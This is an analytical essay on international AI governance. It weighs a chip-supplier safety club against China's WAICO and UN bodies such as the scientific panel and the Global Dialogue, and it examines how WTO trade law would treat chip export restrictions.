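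The club would also protect countries that had no part in building dangerous AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that threats such as an AI-assisted biological attack could do more damage in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. The Cairo Review accepts that security is a legitimate concern but argues that governments too easily use it to hide protectionism, and calls for checks on whether the controls work and what their real purpose is. A club could publish its evidence for each restriction, though this would be awkward for Washington where a restriction's purpose was commercial.

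Finally, the United States already restricts chips on its own. Malaysia had no vote on the licence requirement of November 2026, and a better AI safety law would not address Washington's stated reason for it. A club with a published test would be an improvement for Malaysia or Brazil, though a country that can still buy chips freely would lose some of that freedom. This reply also assumes that the club would replace American controls. If Washington kept its own licences and also required the club's certificate, outsiders would face two barriers.

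### Forms of benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues group the options for benefit sharing into resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money. For a club, it also matters what a country could keep if it took the aid and left.

| Form of aid | What a country keeps if it leaves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Everything delivered, until it wears out or becomes obsolete | Needs power, skilled staff and secure buildings |
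| Cloud computing time | Almost nothing | Depends on a foreign company |
| Use of models on the developer's servers | Almost nothing | Needs internet access and may cost too much |
| Downloadable models | Complete copies | Nobody can recall them |
| Training | The skills of those who stay | Many graduates emigrate |
| Money | Whatever has already arrived | Donors often break their promises |

The central tension, as O'Keefe describes it, is that aid has to be generous enough to attract countries and justify the restrictions, but must not arm a country that takes it and leaves. Suppose the club's chips are worth $100 million a year to a country, and following the rules costs it $30 million a year. If it leaves, its existing chips keep working, so in the first year it loses only new deliveries and repairs, worth perhaps $20 million. That is less than the $30 million it saves, so the country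 gains by leaving, at least for a while. If the club instead provided the same computing power through the cloud, leaving would cost the country the full $100 million a year.

Doubling the gift of chips would raise the first-year loss to $40 million and give the country a reason to stay. But if it left anyway, perhaps after a coup, it would take twice as many chips with it.

Cloud computing avoids this problem but leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign provider, whose government could threaten to cut off access in an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues add that a country could end up more vulnerable than before if donors withdrew benefits it had planned around. A club could promise a year's notice before cutting off computing for public services but keep the right to stop a large training run at once, so that the threat would apply mainly to the use of AI the club was set up to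 control.

Even at low prices, access may be too expensive for many people in poorer countries. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model through its developer's servers cost about $18, which was 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, so markets may solve part of this problem without a club. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as some software firms do, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount.

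Training people is safer, because a teacher or programmer who can adapt a model to a local language poses little danger if the government leaves the club. But only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had reportedly stayed there as of 2022. Training works better when trainees also have local jobs and some computing power, so one form of aid may achieve little without the others.

Money is the most flexible aid. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or create an international fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. The Windfall Clause, proposed by O'Keefe and others in 2019, would have companies promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. But past aid gives little reason for confidence. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. The US export bank approved less than $8 million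 of financing for AI exports between January 2020 and September 2023, too little to buy one large cluster.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and AI tools for narrow purposes such as health care and farming. This aid is valuable and carries little risk, but it gives the club almost no leverage over a country afterwards, because the club can't take back infrastructure such as fibre-optic cables. A sensible package would provide this aid permanently, to build goodwill, and supply large amounts of computing power only through the cloud or in small deliveries.

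### What China offers

China's most attractive offer is the open-weight models that its leading companies publish for free. Anyone can download, adapt and run them without asking for further permission. Governments don't have to pass a safety law to get them, and nobody can take them back.

Running open models still takes hardware. MITSMR Middle East lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Serving millions of people would take far more, but a ministry or university could run a copy on a few dozen chips. A club that tried to control orders that small would have to inspect many of the world's universities.

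Huawei's hardware is a weaker offer, because China doesn't have enough for its own needs. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, the chips would provide as much computing power as about 88,000 H100s, less than that of many individual data centres now being planned. American pressure also discourages buyers. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system using 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

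China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members by August. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, but not India, the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Any state may join, and SESEC's account mentions no safety test that a country must pass. A council of members will make decisions. WAICO's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work.

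Members have their own reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said the country's membership reflected a growing commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI worldwide. Xinhua is Chinese state media and is unlikely to have reported any doubts.

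The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was not yet fully running in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement establishing it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement, that the organisation had 38 founding members and that work was continuing to get it operating (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

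The promised aid is modest so far. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If WAICO's other 37 members took them all, each would get about 27 a year. A club could easily match that. SESEC also asks whether members will really shape the organisation or end up adopting Chinese standards. Critics of a chip club could ask Washington a similar question.

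### The club's bargaining position

Chinese competition weakens a club's appeal most in countries that mainly want to use AI. An African health ministry can download a Chinese model today, so a promise of frontier chips in return for setting up a new regulator may not interest it. Few such countries are about to train dangerous models, so losing them would hurt the club's legitimacy more than immediate safety.

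The club's position is much stronger with governments that want huge data centres, since China cannot yet supply centres of that size. These governments are also the outsiders most likely to host a frontier developer. But their need for the club's chips will shrink if Huawei's output grows, so they have some reason to delay or to sign only short agreements.

Governments can also use one offer to bargain for a better one. If Indonesia can get training from Shanghai, a club has to offer it something better, such as reliable access to advanced chips and a real vote. Poor countries might gain the most from this competition. But both sides might also compete by asking for less, and a club could lower its safety standard to win members until the standard no longer protected anyone.

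Washington may prefer to make countries choose, as its draft letter about China's AI framework suggested. Three of the five countries that came under the US licence requirement in November 2026, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are founding members of WAICO. The other two, Singapore and Thailand, were not on the August list. The official reason for the requirement was diversion, but other governments may still see it as a warning to WAICO's members.

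A safety club would do better to let its members join a Chinese-led club too. Brazil could then send engineers to Shanghai, run Chinese models and still buy Nvidia chips under inspection. Suppliers would worry that some of those chips might end up in China, but inspections address that worry more directly than making Brazil choose between the clubs. Forcing that choice would make membership less attractive without making any AI developer more careful.

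## How could the club be joined to United Nations bodies?

The United Nations gives states without chips an equal vote and has begun to discuss AI, but it cannot stop chip sales. A club of suppliers could stop them but would represent only a few governments. Connecting the two might win wider support for the club's rules and give outsiders some influence over them. The extent of that influence would depend on who wrote the rules and who could block decisions.

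### Regime complexes and nesting

In 2004 the political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a patchwork of overlapping institutions. Victor and Robert Keohane applied it to climate change in 2011. They placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive treaty system and a set of unconnected bodies. They argued that governments' interests differed too much for a single system, and that a looser set of agreements could adapt more easily. They thought that not all regime complexes were good, and proposed judging each by tests such as consistency, accountability and fairness.

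Klein and Patrick apply the idea to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security, and they expect a different membership for each task. A chip club would mainly protect collective security, while a universal body is better suited to building scientific understanding and sharing benefits. They also warn that, with nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate some work and neglect the rest, and that a dissatisfied state can turn to another institution or found a rival one.

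Nesting is a closer connection, in which a small agreement must comply with the rules of a wider one. World trade law, for example, allows customs unions such as the European Union if the members free nearly all trade among themselves and do not raise barriers to others. A chip club could be nested in a UN agreement on which conditions suppliers may attach to chips. No such agreement exists, but trade law already applies to chip exports, so the club would be partly nested even if its founders did not want this.

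Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for a single AI organisation in 2020, drawing on the history of other international regimes. They thought a central body would have more political power and cost governments less, but would probably be slow and struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could do better than a patchwork of separate ones, but that a bad one could do worse if governments were stuck with it. Huw Roberts and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They expected rivalry between states and weak international institutions to prevent the creation of a powerful new AI organisation, and proposed strengthening existing bodies.

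Cost matters most to poorer participants. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, a speaker from the African group Lawyers Hub said that the average African attendee had spent €2,500 to be there, while some others had spent €200. Her remarks appear in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the closing sessions.

Both arguments have some force for chips. Suppliers need to agree on one set of supply rules, because buyers will exploit any differences. Training programmes and human rights guidelines can differ from place to place without undermining each other.

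### What the UN has built

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325, requires them to assess existing research and publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can't tell governments what to do about the dangers they describe.

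The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments, companies and civil society together for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Neither body can inspect a developer, bind a state or impose a penalty. Their work excludes military AI, and they depend on existing UN resources and donations.

The United States let the resolution pass but voted against the list of experts for the panel. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country opposed. Two countries abstained, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. A plan to give a UN body power over chip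 supply would therefore probably divide the suppliers from the start.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of agreement, none of which commits a government to test or limit a frontier model. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI can help development, countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills, AI must respect human rights and protect children, and no government or company can govern AI alone.

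*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds very little in the participants' statements about how to keep AI development from threatening peace or security. It describes universal access to AI technology as the most promising common theme. This is awkward for a chip club, which would ask the same governments to accept conditions on access.

The closing plenary in Geneva was titled "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treats this as a proposal to connect existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. The United Nations calls it only the programme's "closing synthesis". Chatham House concedes that the approach could not bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or China's WAICO, but thinks it could help other countries make their rules compatible.

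Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A chip club could use all three, since its members would need to measure models and describe accidents in the same way.

The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement behind the panel and the Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the two bodies continue, and in what form. South Korea would be well placed to raise the idea of connecting a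 club to the UN, because its diplomat will co-chair the Dialogue and its firms supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain is working through the G20, a group of large economies that is smaller than the UN and broader than a chip club. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the group in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

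- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

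The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany belong to the G20. The Netherlands is represented through the European Union, and Taiwan is absent. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs support from both Washington and Beijing. If both accepted the guardrails, a chip club could adopt them as its test for entry, and China would have trouble dismissing them as Western rules. But the guardrails don't mention chips, so the suppliers would have to link them to chip supply themselves.

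### UN standards with club enforcement

Aviation is an example of a universal body setting rules that individual governments enforce. The council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless a majority of member states reject them, so no single state has a veto. A state that can't comply may notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. ICAO's auditors can publish a warning about a national regulator, but they can't ground an airline.

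The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of other countries' aviation regulators, using ICAO's standards. If it finds that a regulator falls short, it puts the country in Category 2. Airlines from that country may not then open new routes to the United States or expand their existing service there.

Thailand went through both systems. ICAO audited its regulator in January 2015 and published a "significant safety concern" in June. By then Japan and South Korea had blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in December, the same month the European Union decided not to ban any Thai airline. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, after Thailand had reformed its regulator, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until April 2025.

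The audit gave several governments a shared reason to act, so none had to rely only on its own accusation. But each government still decided for itself, and Thailand didn't satisfy the United States until seven and a half years after it had satisfied ICAO. Chip suppliers with the same freedom could refuse a country that the UN had approved. Countries outside the club would have a real say in writing the standard, but to be sure of getting chips, they would need the suppliers to promise in advance to accept the UN's findings.

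No UN body has powers over AI like those ICAO has over civil aviation. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests that the Dialogue could produce a framework for evaluating frontier models, but the Dialogue can't adopt one as a binding standard. For that, the General Assembly would have to create a new agency or rewrite the Dialogue's mandate. Any state could block a standard if the new body worked by consensus. ICAO's voting rule would prevent that, though a supplier could still refuse to enforce the standard.

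The arrangement could also fail because it is slow. A new ICAO standard takes about two years on average. According to the estimate cited in the first section, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold in that time. If governments began work on a threshold of 10^25 operations, then by the time it took effect, models trained with 10^24 might be as capable as models trained with 10^25 were when the work began.

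Taiwan would be in the worst position. It follows ICAO's standards without being a member, and under this plan it would have to enforce AI standards on its largest industry without a vote on them.

### Evidence from the UN panel

The club could write its own rules but use the UN panel's evidence. Its members could promise to meet within 30 days of any panel report of a new danger, and to publish their reasons for tightening chip supply or leaving it unchanged. Parties to the Montreal Protocol already review their limits at least every four years based on expert assessments.

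The club would still make the final decision, so only its members could have a veto. Outsiders would have some protection against invented dangers, because the club would have to respond to evidence from experts it had not chosen.

However, the panel is not set up to give early warning. It synthesises existing research and has no right to examine unreleased models. If a danger appeared a month after one annual report, the next would be 11 months away. At the growth rate given earlier, the largest training runs would by then use about three and a half times as much compute. The panel has begun to publish shorter briefs between reports, but these still depend on what developers and outside researchers have disclosed. In Geneva, Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, warned that AI now changes every quarter while governance works on a yearly schedule.

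A duty to meet and explain would put less pressure on the scientists than automatic restrictions would. Automatic restrictions would save time, but one sentence in a scientific report could then halt billions of dollars of sales. Experts might soften their findings to avoid that, and governments would fight over who sat on the panel. The US government already complains that the UN chose the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

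### A club that opens later

World trade rules grew out of a group of 23 governments that signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), now has 166 members. Newcomers accept the existing rules and negotiate their terms of entry with current members, a process that took China 15 years. By custom, members admit newcomers by consensus, so each member has an effective veto.

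States outside the club can eventually join, but they have little say in its rules and may decide to write their own. In 2001 the Council of Europe, working with the United States, Japan and others, completed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Other countries could join only by invitation, with the consent of every party. India objected that it had not helped to draft the convention. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe but refused to sign, because it saw the rules on access to data stored abroad as a threat to its sovereignty. With support from China and others, Russia then promoted a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The Budapest Convention has more than 75 parties, so the founders' approach did not fail, but the UN treaty now exists alongside it.

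Trager and colleagues would involve outsiders earlier, by having experts and officials from states with and without frontier developers manage the founding talks, with input from all UN members. A chip club could also remove its members' veto over new members by promising to admit any country that passed its test. Otherwise a founder could keep out a country for reasons unrelated to safety, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block India or Pakistan.

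### Separate bodies that share information

The club and the UN could also work separately, with no veto over each other's decisions, but exchange information. The club could send the UN its test methods, incident reports and reasons for refusing to supply chips, and UN bodies could pass on scientific findings and complaints.

This would be the easiest connection for the current US government to accept. When Lovelace rejected UN authority over AI, she also said the administration would support "like-minded nations working together". Taiwan could take part in the club without anyone settling its status at the UN. Governments could start now, because the Dialogue's mandate already includes sharing lessons and making different countries' rules compatible.

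But outsiders would gain only information. This could be useful to a country whose hospitals had just bought access to a faulty model, though not to one that wanted chips. Members could also end up sharing almost nothing if they withheld whatever their companies considered secret or their intelligence services considered sensitive. A written minimum would help, such as a duty to report every refusal and every serious incident within a fixed time.

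### A complaint from Brazil

Suppose a club exists and the UN panel reports that models above a certain size can help people make a dangerous virus. The members agree to fill orders of more than 1,000 advanced chips only for buyers in countries that require developers to test their models for this ability. Brazil has no such law, so Taiwan refuses to license a Brazilian company's chip order. Brazil could turn to several UN bodies.

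| UN body | What Brazil could get | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | A hearing, and perhaps a mention in the co-chairs' summary | The summary binds nobody |
| Scientific panel | Another brief on the evidence | The panel may not recommend a policy |
| General Assembly | A resolution against the club, or a request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice | Brazil needs enough votes, and neither result is binding |
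| Security Council | A binding order | Any of the five permanent members can veto it |

Taiwan belongs to none of these bodies. It does belong to the WTO, so Brazil could bring a case against it there.

Article XI of the GATT generally forbids governments from restricting exports through bans, quotas or licences. Under Article I, any advantage a government gives to exports bound for one member must be given to exports bound for all members. Taiwan would probably break both rules if it allowed chip exports to Germany but blocked them to Brazil. Article XI exempts duties, so it would allow an export duty, but the duty would still breach Article I if only some countries had to pay it. Renting out computing power is a service, so a separate agreement covers it.

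Taiwan would therefore need an exception. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to whether restrictions on AI products and their inputs comply with trade law. One possible defence is Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government may not use such measures to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or to disguise a restriction on trade. The panel's report would help Taiwan show that the danger was real. Brazil could reply that a milder measure, such as inspecting the data centre, would work as well.

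The closest precedent is a dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the ban was applied, because the United States had insisted on essentially its own rules, negotiated seriously with only some countries and given applicants no proper hearing. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that worked as well and offered talks to more countries. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

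The ruling is encouraging for a club that judges countries by results and gives each a fair hearing. But it concerned imports, and WTO judges have not decided whether a government may withhold exports to change another country's AI law.

Exempting the United States would badly damage Taiwan's case. Congress has not made testing compulsory either, so if Taiwan kept sending chips to American data centres, it would be punishing Brazil for something it tolerated in its largest customer's country.

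Taiwan could also try the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that only the government concerned can judge whether the exception applies. When China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place for security disputes. WTO panels disagree and have ruled on such claims themselves. In 2019 one accepted Russia's claim of an emergency over Ukraine, and in 2022 others rejected an American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

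If Taiwan withheld chips from Brazil, it would have difficulty defending the restriction under the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. The exception covers measures taken during an emergency in international relations, and Taiwan has no such emergency with Brazil. It also covers goods for a military establishment, but a commercial data centre would rarely qualify. A binding Security Council order would give Taiwan a stronger defence, because Article XXI protects measures that carry out obligations under the UN Charter. China and Russia could each veto such an order.

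A safety club fits the health exception better than the security exception, which is better suited to an embargo on a military rival. Members relying on the health exception would have to treat countries alike, as supporters of a safety club already promise to do.

Even a strong case might not get Brazil its chips. Brazil and Taiwan would normally have to consult for 60 days, and a ruling could take another year or more. Taiwan could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The appeal would leave the ruling without legal force. Brazil, Japan, China and the European Union have agreed to settle such appeals among themselves by arbitration, but Taiwan, South Korea and the United States had not joined by mid-2025.

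A 2022 Brazilian law allows retaliation when the other side appeals a WTO ruling to the Appellate Body, which can't hear cases, so Brazil might put new tariffs on Taiwanese exports. But WTO remedies generally don't make up for past losses, and by the time Brazil got one, the chips it had ordered might be a generation old. Brazil would probably get chips sooner by passing a testing law.

A club could offer a faster remedy through its own review board, with some members from outside the club and a deadline of perhaps 90 days. This would help Brazil more than a General Assembly resolution would. It would also strengthen Taiwan's defence at the WTO, since the United States lost the first shrimp case partly because it had not provided a fair hearing.

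### Rival forums and borrowed approval

Critics of regime complexes worry that states will choose whichever forum suits them. Within about three weeks in summer 2026, Washington held a Pax Silica summit, the UN met in Geneva and China founded WAICO. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts the Geneva meeting among that summer's rival gatherings.

A government that failed a chip club's test could ask WAICO to endorse its rules instead. The endorsement might embarrass the club, but it would not get the country any Nvidia chips. As long as substitutes for those chips are scarce, other forums threaten the club's reputation more than its control over supply. Cihon and his co-authors add that a choice of forum can be useful, for example when one body is deadlocked. The United States would also be poorly placed to criticize governments for turning to another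 forum, since it rejected UN authority over AI and built Pax Silica.

A club could draw attention and money away from the UN. This is a greater danger than the club taking over the UN's work, because the Dialogue has dealt mostly with development, skills and human rights. The Dialogue has no budget of its own, and the suppliers' governments, several of them rich, might send senior officials to the club and junior ones to the UN. Chatham House notes that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Dialogue but could give it lower priority. If a club formed before the September 2027 review, governments would have to decide at the review whether they still wanted both.

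Outsiders would be worse off if the UN approved the club's rules without being able to change them. The Security Council did something similar in 2005, when it strongly urged all states to follow the FATF's rules against money laundering, which a few dozen governments had written. A chip club could seek a similar endorsement from the General Assembly. Its members would give up nothing, and if Brazil, for example, objected to being refused chips, they could point out that the UN had endorsed their rules.

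The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the broad membership that gives the UN legitimacy also makes agreement harder. Suppliers will therefore be tempted to ask the UN to approve a finished text instead of negotiating one with 193 governments. States without chips can offer the suppliers little at the UN besides their approval, so they should withhold it until they get something binding in return, such as an independent review of refusals or a vote on the safety standard.
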